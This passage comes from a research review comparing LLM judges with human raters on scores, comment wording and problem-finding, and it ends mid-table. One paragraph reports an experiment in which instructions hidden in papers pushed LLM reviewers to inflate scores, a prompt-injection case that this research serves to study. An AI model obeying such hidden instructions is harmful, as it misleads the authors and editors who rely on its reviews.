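These shifts don't show why the scores differ, because a missing convention, a general reluctance to give top scores, and habits learned from similar training data would all produce much the same pattern. The judges' instructions can't be the whole explanation. They told the LLM judges to choose the lower level when a text contradicted itself, but Jev never saw them and still gave lower scores on ELLIPSE than Gemini and DeepSeek did.

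The Decider's results are harder to reconcile with the theory that the text lacks what a judge needs. It read the same descriptions as the other judges, without any sample essays, yet it matched 47% of the ELLIPSE scores with no shift, almost as well as a trained rater. Nothing known about its training explains this. Rao and Callison-Burch propose testing the theory by giving the judges sample essays for each level, or by giving untrained people the judges' text, but they did neither.

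### Why agreement among judges doesn't settle who is right

On all seven panels with ordered levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. On HelpSteer2, the average quadratic-weighted kappa across the three LLM judges and Jev was 0.66 between two judges and 0.31 between a judge and the human score. This agreement does not by itself show that the judges detect something that people missed.

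Some of this pattern can arise if the judges are all stricter or more lenient than people by the same amount, as with the equally lenient raters that Eckes describes. Careless human ratings would have a similar effect, since they lower agreement between people and judges but not among judges.

HelpSteer2's correctness score is also a doubtful measure of correctness. It is meant to show whether a reply has the relevant facts and no errors, but it correlates at 0.94 with the score for overall helpfulness. The annotators may have given helpful replies high marks for correctness without checking them closely. The judges' kappa with the human scores was only 0.16 to 0.30 on correctness, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 on verbosity (the amount of detail), which is easy to see. A judge that checked every fact correctly might still disagree with the human correctness scores.

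In some cases the judges seem to have been right. One ChatGPT answer in the LFQA panel claimed that an SD card "doesn't require a power supply". Two of the three crowd workers rated the answer entirely accurate, while every judge rated it partially accurate and the LLM judges identified the error. An SD card draws power from the device it is in, so the top rating was too generous. It is less clear whether the judges were too strict, because the scale has a level between those two ratings for answers with minor inaccuracies.

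But judges also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges choose the better of two replies in cases where the right choice was already known. They estimated how many independent judges the group was worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the effective number is about 3.5. This number measures how much independent evidence the judges provide, so it doesn't mean that three or four judges would be as accurate as ten.

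More accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together are worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

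Lenient judges agree with one another too, as in the health chatbot study. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave scores that averaged 23 and 10 points higher than people's. The models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores. Strict and lenient judges can each agree among themselves, so their agreement can't show which scores are correct.

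Agreement between people and LLM judges doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. They also checked, mostly automatically, whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations that people rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed this check, almost exactly the failure rate for all 150. Two LLM judges had rank correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85 with the people's satisfaction scores, as high as the agreement among the people. Satisfaction isn't the same as success, so these ratings weren't necessarily wrong. But the people's ratings of how helpful the agent seemed were no better a guide to whether it had completed the task.

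### Evidence from student writing

Strict LLM judges are common in educational research, although they score student essays rather than assistant replies. Sunkavalli preregistered an audit of LLM essay scoring, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The 12 judges scored each Brazilian essay three times on five competencies. They returned only scores, so the audit does not cover comments.

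On the study's Brazilian essays, 11 of the 12 judges gave lower scores than the human graders, by 23 to 189 points out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, and only Llama 3.3 70B was more lenient than the graders, scoring 30 points higher. The study's English essays are a better test of whether judges are stricter than people, because two trained raters scored them, while the Brazilian graders are unknown. All 11 judges that scored the English essays gave lower averages than the raters on all four sets, by 1% to 42% of the score range. Rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably, so their ranking by strictness is less certain than the finding that they are generally stricter than people.

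New versions of a model could be much stricter or more lenient than the old ones. Sunkavalli made five such comparisons on the Brazilian essays, and each change was larger than chance would explain.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
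| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so it makes little sense to call a model family strict. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, and its software may have caused some of these changes.

The averages also combine opposite results for weak and strong essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. These figures exaggerate how much the judges narrowed the range of scores, because the essays with the highest human scores include some whose grader was unusually generous, and any second grader would tend to score those lower.

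The English essays allowed a fairer test because Sunkavalli could sort them by one rater's scores and compare the judges with the other rater. Compression remained clear on two of the four sets, was absent on a third, and reversed on the fourth. So at least on some material, a judge that is strict on average may be much less strict, or even lenient, toward weak work.

*Judging the Judges: A Rasch Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Raters*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), applied the many-facet Rasch model to scores from an English language arts assessment. The LLM was about as severe as the human expert overall, but more lenient on the development of ideas and more severe on language conventions. Their scores agreed well, but they recommended different feedback. The LLM's severity on language conventions resembles the ELLIPSE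 result for grammar. Mathew and colleagues, cited by Rao and Callison-Burch, similarly found that LLM essay graders penalize small errors that people discount.

### Rubric, rater or material?

The kind of question may be one reason why some results are strict and others lenient. GPT-5.1 was most lenient on an assistant's overall impression, such as whether it felt human, while the judges in the rubric study applied written criteria. However, *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a judge that was strict about human-likeness. It scored how much simulated users' messages resembled real ones, and with a separate 1–5 scale for each aspect of style, it gave an average of 1.63 where people gave 2.23. This judge rated users' messages, though, and not an assistant's.

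Other results don't fit this explanation. The judges of the Indian health chatbots scored four criteria separately and were still lenient. The judges that Wang and colleagues compared with payment experts were also lenient, although the judges and experts shared a rubric. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), experts and LLM judges applied a rubric to students' math solutions, and the judges tended to be too generous when a solution looked plausible or reached the right answer. In two of the published examples, the judge identified the student's main error but still gave too many points.

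Sunkavalli's study also counts against it, because the judges were strict when scoring each English essay on an overall impression. Sunkavalli also had 11 judges give some of the Brazilian essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. This made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the format affects strictness, but not in a consistent direction.

The type of human rater explains even less. Crowd workers were stricter than the judge in the customer-service study but more generous than the judges on the FED panels. Payment experts were stricter than the judges, while trained essay raters were more generous.

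The type of text being judged seems a better explanation. Many of the strict results come from learners' essays, school essays and old chatbots, which have visible weaknesses in almost every sentence. Most of the lenient results come from recent assistants, which write fluently even when they are wrong. LLM judges may compare everything with polished writing, while people make allowances for a learner or a simple chatbot. The judges would then be strict about clumsy wording and lenient about errors in well-written text. This would also explain why the LLM in the AERA study was strict on language conventions but lenient on ideas, and why judges were lenient toward plausible math solutions.

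HelpSteer2 is the main problem for this hypothesis, because its texts are assistants' replies and all three LLM judges were strict. Its correctness scores are questionable, but that may not explain the whole offset. The SD card answer is another exception, since it was fluent but contained a factual error that the judges detected and most of the crowd workers missed.

Some of the contrast between strict and lenient results may also come from the choice of judge models. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 produced many of the lenient results, but neither the rubric study nor Sunkavalli's audit used them. One update to Claude Sonnet changed the average score it gave essays by 13% of the scale, which is more than most of the offsets on assistants' replies.

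## How do LLM judges word their praise, and how does it affect the score?

No published study seems to compare how LLM judges and people word their comments on the same assistant replies, so there is little direct evidence of how judges word their praise. In two studies where people and LLM judges assessed texts by language models, the researchers read the judges' reasons but didn't count words. Studies that count words or measure tone mostly use other material, such as reviews of scientific papers and comments on students' work.

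### Comparing two vocabularies

Suppose the word "clear" makes up 60 of every 1,000 words in an LLM judge's comments and 15 of every 1,000 in people's comments. The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times any other word occurs. Dividing the judge's odds by people's odds gives the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (60 / 940) / (15 / 985) ≈ 4.2

Researchers usually take the logarithm, here about 1.43, so that a word people prefer just as strongly gets −1.43.

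Rare words cause trouble. If the judge writes "exemplary" twice and people never write it, the odds ratio is infinite, although two uses could easily be chance. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds some imaginary uses of each word to both sets of comments. In the version that Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used in *Marked Pedagogies*, common words get more of these extra uses than rare ones, in proportion to their share of the two sets combined. Dividing the smoothed log-odds ratio by its standard error then gives a z-score, which shows how far the difference exceeds what chance would produce:

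standard error ≈ √(1 / smoothed judge count + 1 / smoothed human count)

If each set has 1,000 words and the smoothing adds 200 more, the odds ratio for "clear" falls from 4.2 to 3.1, with a z-score of 4.7. The ratio for "exemplary" is 11, but its z-score is only 1.0. Tan and colleagues ignored words with a z-score between −1.96 and 1.96, so they would have kept "clear" and dropped "exemplary". They also required a word to appear at least 30 times.

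Tan and colleagues compared LLM comments with other LLM comments, not with people's. Four models commented on the same 600 school essays under prompts that described the students differently. When a prompt mentioned a student's race, disability or status as an English learner, the comments often contained more praise and less substantive criticism, even though the essays were identical. The lists of words distinctive to each description stabilized at about 300 essays per description, which suggests that a comparison of judges and people would need a similar number of comments.

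### Vocabulary and tone in other kinds of feedback

The largest comparison of vocabulary between LLMs and people concerns peer review. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 LLMs review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences and compared the results with the official reviews. For the 30 most prominent nouns and adjectives in each reviewer's vocabulary, they calculated whether the word occurred more in the lists of strengths or of weaknesses:

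valence = (uses in strengths − uses in weaknesses) / total uses

A word with 30 uses in strengths and 10 in weaknesses has a valence of 0.5. Most of the LLMs' prominent words had negative valences, so the models used a wider vocabulary for criticism than for praise. The LLMs also shared more of their prominent words with one another than with people, even across companies. "Robust", "completeness", "code", "procedure" and "loss" kept recurring.

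Li and colleagues call this a shared evaluative vocabulary, which seems a little overstated, since "code" and "loss" are machine learning topics rather than words of praise or blame. Some of the shared vocabulary may also come from the template that all the LLMs filled in, whose criteria included the availability of code and data. The human reviewers used the conferences' own forms. Their prominent words leaned toward weaknesses too, so it is unclear how unusual the LLMs' narrow vocabulary for praise is.

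The evidence that LLMs repeat themselves is a bit stronger. The share of distinct words in a review was 0.73 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the LLMs. Longer texts tend to repeat more words, and the LLMs wrote longer reviews. But Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest share even though its reviews were the shortest of any LLM's and not much longer than people's, averaging 194 words compared with 155.

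*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) looks at praise more directly, in polite feedback on a person's work. "Awesome" and "great" were typical of people, and "fabulous" and "excellent" of LLMs. The paper describes the LLMs' choices as more formal, which fits "excellent" better than "fabulous". A classifier told human from LLM feedback with 83% accuracy, but it did little better than chance, at 54%, at identifying the feedback that people preferred. The recognizable LLM style therefore apparently didn't matter much to readers.

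LLMs may be less blunt when they disapprove. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two LLMs evaluated a person in a short scenario. "Sexist" was among the five words people used most when they condemned the person, but it wasn't in the top five for GPT-4o or Claude, which used words such as "gender" and "medical". Claude used "gender" 805 times, but both models wrote more than people did, so a proper comparison needs rates rather than raw counts.

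*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) uses VADER, a program that rates the tone of a text from −1 to +1, to compare university instructors' and LLMs' comments on students' answers. More than 80% of the LLMs' comments had a positive tone, compared with 56.3% of the instructors' comments. For the weakest answers (grades 0 to 2), the instructors' average tone was −0.07, while the LLMs' averages ranged from +0.17 to +0.26. The LLMs' tone hardly changed with the grade, so a student couldn't have told from the tone alone whether an answer was good or failing.

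Part of this gap may come from VADER, which adds up ratings of single words from a fixed list. The list rates "improve" as positive, so a comment that an answer "could improve" can count as positive even though it is a criticism. The LLMs in this study often gave generic suggestions for improvement. This measurement problem does not as easily explain the lack of variation between good and bad answers.

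### What judges credited in counseling sessions

The most detailed comparison of the reasons LLM judges and people give when rating AI output comes from counseling. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, studied 18 Japanese-language sessions about problems at work, in which language models played both the counselor and the client. The counselor was GPT-4 Turbo with a minimal instruction in six sessions, GPT-4 Turbo with a structured prompt in another six, and Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt in the last six. The structured prompt led the counselor from the client's concern to goals, past attempts, resources and next steps. Before each question, the counselor also had to make two reflections, restating what the client had expressed.

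Fifteen counseling experts rated the sessions without knowing which counselor was which. Eleven of them had at least ten years of experience, and each session received ratings from eight to ten experts. Four of the five rating scales came from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of giving advice:

- Cultivating change talk is encouraging the client to speak in favor of change.
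- Softening sustain talk is responding well when the client argues for leaving things as they are.
- Partnership is treating the client as an equal.
- Empathy is understanding the client's feelings and perspective.

The fifth scale was overall quality, and all five ran from 1 to 5. Four LLM judges scored every session three times on each scale and gave a reason with each score. The table shows how far above or below the experts' scores the judges' scores were on average.

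| Judge | Overall quality | Sustain talk | Empathy | Partnership | Change talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 | +0.69 | +0.46 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 | +0.99 | +0.76 | +0.73 |
| Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 | +0.62 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 | +0.42 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The offsets for overall quality are 29% to 48% of the scale, larger than most of the offsets on other assistants. Claude Opus 4.8 was very close to the experts on partnership and change talk, so its leniency depended on the question. Kiuchi and colleagues also compared lower and maximum reasoning settings for three of the judges. At the maximum setting, the overall offset was larger for Claude (+1.17 compared with +0.83) and Gemini, and about the same for GPT-5.5.

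In their reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress toward a plan. The experts instead criticized counselors for being directive, reflecting feelings only superficially, doing little to develop the client's own reasons for change, and evaluating the client rather than collaborating. To an expert in motivational interviewing, quick progress toward a plan can be a fault, because the client hasn't had time to work out what they want.

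Claude's reasons came closest to the experts' concerns, and its scores were also closest to theirs overall. GPT-5.5's reasons mentioned formulaic wording and limited emotional depth in some sessions, but Kiuchi and colleagues thought it didn't lower its scores enough for these faults, especially on overall quality, sustain talk and empathy.

The scores themselves show a similar gap between noticing a fault and counting it. These are the averages for the six sessions in which GPT-4 Turbo had only the minimal instruction:

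| Rater | Change talk | Sustain talk | Partnership | Empathy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.54 | 2.87 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.56 | 4.44 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.44 | 4.53 | 2.61 | 3.47 | 4.61 |
| Fable 5 | 2.33 | 4.03 | 1.94 | 2.64 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.33 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 4.03 |

The experts' overall rating is about the average of their other four ratings. Gemini, Fable 5 and Claude all rated partnership in these sessions more strictly than the experts did, yet gave the sessions more than 4 out of 5 overall. Gemini also criticized the counselor for leading with advice and collaborating only superficially. But each judge scored each scale in a separate request, so it couldn't see its own low scores when it rated overall quality.

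This leniency also changed which version of the counselor scored higher. The experts rated GPT-4 Turbo 0.83 points higher overall with the structured prompt than with the minimal instruction. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both rated the minimal version higher, by 0.47 points. Claude rated the two versions about equally, and only Gemini clearly ranked them in the same order as the experts. The minimal version tended to give a lot of advice, which a judge that credits quick planning might reward, although Kiuchi and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

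After the scoring, Kiuchi and colleagues asked the judges in separate requests to suggest improvements. All four judges most often recommended deeper reflections that bring out unspoken feelings, values or doubts, which was close to the experts' main complaint. The judges could therefore identify the problem when asked to improve the session, but because they had to suggest something, their suggestions don't show how serious they judged the problem to be.

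The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales, where 1 means that differences between sessions account for all the variation in scores. For softening sustain talk it was 0.03, so one expert's score was almost useless for telling sessions apart. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so the counselors had little sustain talk to soften. A judge might have scored the absence of resistance as success.

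Disagreement among the experts can't easily explain the overall offsets. Averaging about nine ratings reduces random error to roughly 0.3 points or less per session, and the smallest overall offset is 1.17. But averaging doesn't correct for severity that the whole panel shares, and the experts weren't trained together to use the scales. The comparison of reasons is less certain than the comparison of scores, because Kiuchi and colleagues read the comments without coding them, and several of the experts also co-wrote the study.

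### Stock praise and literal readings

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons a judge gave when rating much shorter texts. Five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with math teachers. Each sentence was supposed to convey what the speaker meant without repeating or summarizing their words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the interpretations on ready-made criteria from Amazon's evaluation service. Trained human raters scored a sample of 60, with three raters for each.

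Claude's stock praise for coherence was as uninformative as its scores. It gave 59 of the 60 the top score, and its explanations typically called a sentence "logically cohesive" whenever it contained no contradiction or obvious error in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interpretations often stopped mid-sentence, but Claude still gave them an average of 4.88 out of 5 for coherence across all 712 excerpts. People gave the 12 Gemini interpretations in their sample an average of 4.06.

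Claude's explanations were more varied for faithfulness, which is whether an interpretation stays within what the source supports. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 on average, but Claude gave it 2 because it added information that the speaker hadn't stated. Another excerpt began "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave this 2.22, while Claude gave it 5 and called it faithful.

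Han and colleagues conclude that Claude rewarded literal correspondence and penalized reasonable inference. The astonished interviewer example fits this conclusion well, but the teacher example fits it less well. A strictly literal judge should have objected there, because the published part of the excerpt doesn't mention extensive experience.

When scoring correctness, Claude tended to credit interpretations that had the right topic and format. For example, it gave 5 to a sentence stating only that an interviewee was discussing professional development, with the explanation that it accurately summarized the speaker's point. Human raters gave the sentence 2.44, since the speaker was only introducing a topic.

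These examples aren't typical, because Han and colleagues chose them for their large score differences. Some of the gap may also come from the human figures averaging three criteria (accuracy, nuance and coherence), while each of Claude's scores covers one.

### Does the score follow the comment?

When a judge overrates a reply, its comment may match the inflated score and be misleading too, as when Claude wrongly called the interpretation faithful. Or the comment may name a real fault that the score doesn't reflect, as GPT-5.5's comments sometimes did in the counseling study. A developer who reads the comments could catch the second kind of leniency but would probably miss the first.

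If comments and scores were closely linked, a judge that gave the same score as a person would also tend to give similar reasons. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) tested this in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, using 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. Seven LLMs and a certified rater scored the emails from 0 to 6 and explained their scores. Hua and colleagues converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar each LLM's explanations were to the rater's, with 1 as the maximum.

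| Judge | Quadratic-weighted kappa with the rater | Similarity at the same score | Similarity one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that explanations were more similar when the scores matched, but their figures show the opposite for six of the seven judges when the scores were one point apart. The differences are mostly small, and each average covers at most 19 emails, so there is probably no clear relationship between a one-point gap and similarity. Four judges gave some scores two points away from the rater's, and their explanations for those emails were less similar, but none of them had more than four such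 emails.

Comparing the judges also gives little support for a close link between similar explanations and similar scores. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores, but its explanations were among the least similar to the rater's. OpenAI o1 had the most similar explanations when scores matched, but ranked only fifth on score agreement. A judge can therefore give the same score as a person for different reasons, or give a different score with much the same explanation.

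The measure of similarity is flawed because Hua and colleagues first removed all non-English characters from the explanations. The emails were in Chinese, so this would have deleted any Chinese phrase that a rater or judge quoted as evidence, and with it some of the most specific parts of the comments.

Hua and colleagues also found that different LLMs' explanations resembled one another more for good emails than for bad ones. This fits with the narrow vocabulary LLMs use for praise when they review papers. But there may be less to single out in a good email, and the study doesn't show whether human raters' praise is more varied.

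Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) studied the link between comment and score on a much larger scale in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Six GPT and Llama models scored more than 5,000 essays by school and university students and explained their scores. The researchers picked out the sentences in these explanations that mentioned a criterion such as organization or grammar, and a classifier labeled each one as praise or criticism.

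Essays with higher LLM scores received more praise and less criticism. The pattern was clearest in essays by university students learning English, where criticism nearly disappeared at the highest scores. In one set of school essays, the pattern was clear for content, organization and awareness of audience, but irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions such as spelling.

Praise usually covered fewer topics than criticism did. On a set of school stories about patience, roughly 60% of GPT-4.1's praise concerned ideas, while about half of Llama 2's concerned style. Conventions made up no more than 10% of any model's praise.

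Mathew and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each LLM's scores from how often it praised and criticized different aspects of the writing. For the stories, praise for ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's scores. GPT-3.5's scores were more closely associated with criticism of conventions, style and organization. These results don't show that praising the ideas made GPT-4.1 raise its score, since a good story would lead to both the praise and the high score.

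The comments are also unlikely to have influenced the scores, because the prompt asked for the score first and the explanation afterward. Language models write their answers from beginning to end, so the explanation could depend on the score but not the reverse. GPT-5 mini, one of the six models, may be an exception because it reasons before it answers, so it may have weighed strengths and weaknesses first. The study therefore shows that LLMs can justify a score consistently after giving it, but it doesn't establish whether generous wording causes generous scores.

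The LLMs' explanations were consistent, but their scores didn't agree well with people's. On the two sets of school essays, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.72 between two human raters but below 0.30 between any LLM and a human rater. The LLMs tended to score weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Their comments help explain why. They often gave short, undeveloped essays credit for addressing the question, and they pointed out small language errors in the essays that people rated highest.

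In the comparison of university instructors and LLMs, the LLMs' tone barely changed with the instructors' grades. Mathew and colleagues instead grouped comments by the LLMs' own scores, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. A judge that overrates weak answers can match its tone to its own scores and still sound much the same about answers that people grade very differently.

### Comments and scores that don't match

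Even in Mathew and colleagues' data, some comments don't fit their scores. Human raters gave full marks to a story about a student who waits patiently for a new dog. GPT-3.5 wrote that the story had minimal errors and consistent grammar, punctuation and spelling, but gave it 2 out of 3 for conventions. The rubric requires "consistent, appropriate use" of these conventions for a 3, so the comment fits a 3. The mismatch made the judge strict here, while mismatches in the counseling study and in the two math solutions from *RealMath-Eval* made the judge lenient.

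A judge that uses critical words doesn't always score strictly either. In the peer-review study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models whose prominent words leaned most toward weaknesses. GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than people at two of the three conferences, while Gemini generally rated them higher than people. The reviews had separate lists of strengths and weaknesses, though, so a model could use many different critical words even if its overall assessment wasn't negative.

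A direct test would give a judge the same reply several times with different comments already attached, and ask only for a score. None of these studies did that. Li and colleagues came closest with a manipulation experiment, in which they hid in each paper an instruction to write a positive review. They then looked at papers that had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

For papers from the 2023 ICLR conference, the hidden instruction made GPT-4o mini raise 92% of these scores, always to 8 or more, the level of a clear acceptance. But it listed fewer weaknesses for only 21% of the papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised only 13% of its scores but listed fewer weaknesses for 41% of the papers. Its shorter lists may be partly due to chance, because even a small change to the input can alter how many weaknesses a model lists. GPT-4o mini's result is harder to attribute to chance because it raised nearly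 all the scores, usually without listing fewer weaknesses. However, Li and colleagues counted the weaknesses without measuring how severe they sounded, so GPT-4o mini may have described the same weaknesses more mildly.

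## Do LLM judges find more problems than people do, and are the problems real?

LLM judges often list more problems than people do, although one large comparison found the opposite. A longer list can contain more real problems, more false ones, or both. Most of the evidence comes from comments and checklists rather than scores, and more of it concerns code, student writing and software design than chat replies.

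Suppose an assistant's reply has five real problems. An annotator flags two problems, both real. An LLM judge flags eight, of which four are real. Precision, the share of flagged problems that are real, is 2/2 = 1 for the annotator and 4/8 = 0.5 for the judge. Recall, the share of real problems flagged, is 2/5 = 0.4 for the annotator and 4/5 = 0.8 for the judge. The judge finds twice as many real problems, but half of the problems it flags aren't real. Some studies combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). That gives 0.57 for the annotator and 0.62 for the judge, so two quite different lists can have similar F1 scores.

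Calculating recall requires a complete list of the real problems, which rarely exists. Researchers therefore often insert known errors into a text and count how many a judge catches. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which used this method on scientific papers, points out that the method can't measure precision. A comment on an unaltered passage may identify a mistake that was already there or an imaginary one, and only an expert can tell which. If a language model inserted the errors, they may be the kind that language models notice easily, which would make recall look too high.

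### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

The best-known comparison is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes an OpenAI model called CriticGPT. The researchers trained this version of GPT-4 on people's ratings of critiques, and it commented on Python code from ChatGPT's replies. Contractors first hid subtle bugs in the code and described each one. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing LLM critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

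CriticGPT, ordinary ChatGPT and other contractors then reviewed the code. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both models still caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did.

Contractors read four critiques side by side without knowing who had written them, and rated each one on scales from 1 to 7. They rated whether the critique had pointed out the hidden bug, which is similar to recall. They also rated whether it contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one fake problem, with 1 for no, 4 for unsure and 7 for yes.

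The last two questions don't measure precision, because a longer critique has more chances to include a bad comment. If each comment had a 10% chance of describing an invented problem, 10% of critiques with one comment would contain an invented problem, compared with 34% of critiques with four. CriticGPT made about four comments per critique in its standard setting, and the contractors tended to make fewer comments without its help than with it. Raters also agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had mentioned the known bug.

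On both questions, the models did much worse than people. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate quite high. In one published example, a function was supposed to open files only from a certain folder. CriticGPT correctly identified that the code would also accept files from a folder with a similar name. But it also listed as a problem that the code opened files only for reading, although the request hadn't mentioned writing.

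Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. A person had already caught every bug in this set, so the set left out bugs that people tend to miss.

McAleese and colleagues also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The contractors often kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and much more thorough than unaided contractors' critiques. They had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than unaided contractors'. Raters preferred them to unaided critiques 60% of the time, about the same as for CriticGPT alone, so removing the bad comments doesn't seem to have made raters prefer the critiques more often.

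The part of the study closest to everyday feedback on assistants used replies that a first annotator had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one, a contractor reviewed the reply with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the reply's rating. When a second contractor rated such replies without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

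This suggests that people overlook serious problems, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only replies that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critique may have persuaded some contractors. About three quarters of the flagged replies had no problem that serious, though some of those flags may have correctly identified minor problems.

### Missed errors and false alarms in other studies

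Newer evidence on false alarms comes mostly from material other than chat replies, but *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes general chat among its nine tasks, along with translation, math and coding. In that study, 35 models critiqued replies of varying quality, and human annotators categorized the faults in the critiques. The most common fault was missing an error or failing to give a useful suggestion, rather than treating correct content as wrong. Good replies were the hardest to critique because nearly half of their errors were subtle.

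Lan and colleagues fixed the score of the human-annotated reference critiques at 8 in advance, and GPT-4 gave its own critiques 7.81 on average. GPT-4 had also drafted the references, which people then corrected. The small gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 nearly matched people.

A judge asked for criticism may always find something to criticize. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims with known flaws, and a researcher read 100 of the reviews. Every review raised at least one concern, but only 44 identified the known flaw. Some of the concerns in the other 56 may have been valid, so 56% isn't a false alarm rate.

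Giving a judge faultless work is a cleaner test of whether the problems it reports are real. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) includes a test with 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B called seven of them defective and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five, while o3-mini and the reasoning model that DeepSeek offers through its own service flagged none. This second DeepSeek model also caught 67 of 75 defective queries, compared with Claude's 64, so it didn't avoid false alarms by missing more faults. With only 15 correct queries, the differences between models could be due to chance.

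Reviews of scientific papers provide the best evidence that LLM judges can list more problems than people do and that most of those problems can be real. In *PRISM* (2026), an LLM system called Reviewer2 identified 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, while human reviewers identified 31% and 25%. About 3.6% of the flaws that Reviewer2 listed were invented, compared with 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. All the invented flaws were minor, so they do less harm, but they could still waste an author's time.

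Two models from the same company can also make opposite mistakes. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), GPT-4o marked too many errors in summaries, which gave it high recall, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually right. Both agreed with human annotators less than two groups of annotators agreed with each other. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result for LLMs, which made mistakes about as often as skilled crowd workers across three tasks, including translation.

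### Comments on graduate writing

Unlike people, LLMs rarely leave a comment box empty. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 141 literature reviews by graduate students who were not native English speakers. Assessors who had taught English professionally scored each review on nine criteria, such as structure and grammar, and could add a comment to each score. Three LLMs got the same guidance and were also told that comments were optional.

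The table shows the three assessors who covered the most reviews. An LLM extracted the problems from everyone's comments. The last column is the average number of problems per comment times the number of comments per review.

| Assessor | Criteria with a comment | Comments naming a problem | Problems per comment | Problems per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 24% | 97% | 3.8 | about 8 |
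| Human C | 100% | 56% | 1.3 | about 12 |
| Human F | 90% | 63% | 1.3 | about 11 |
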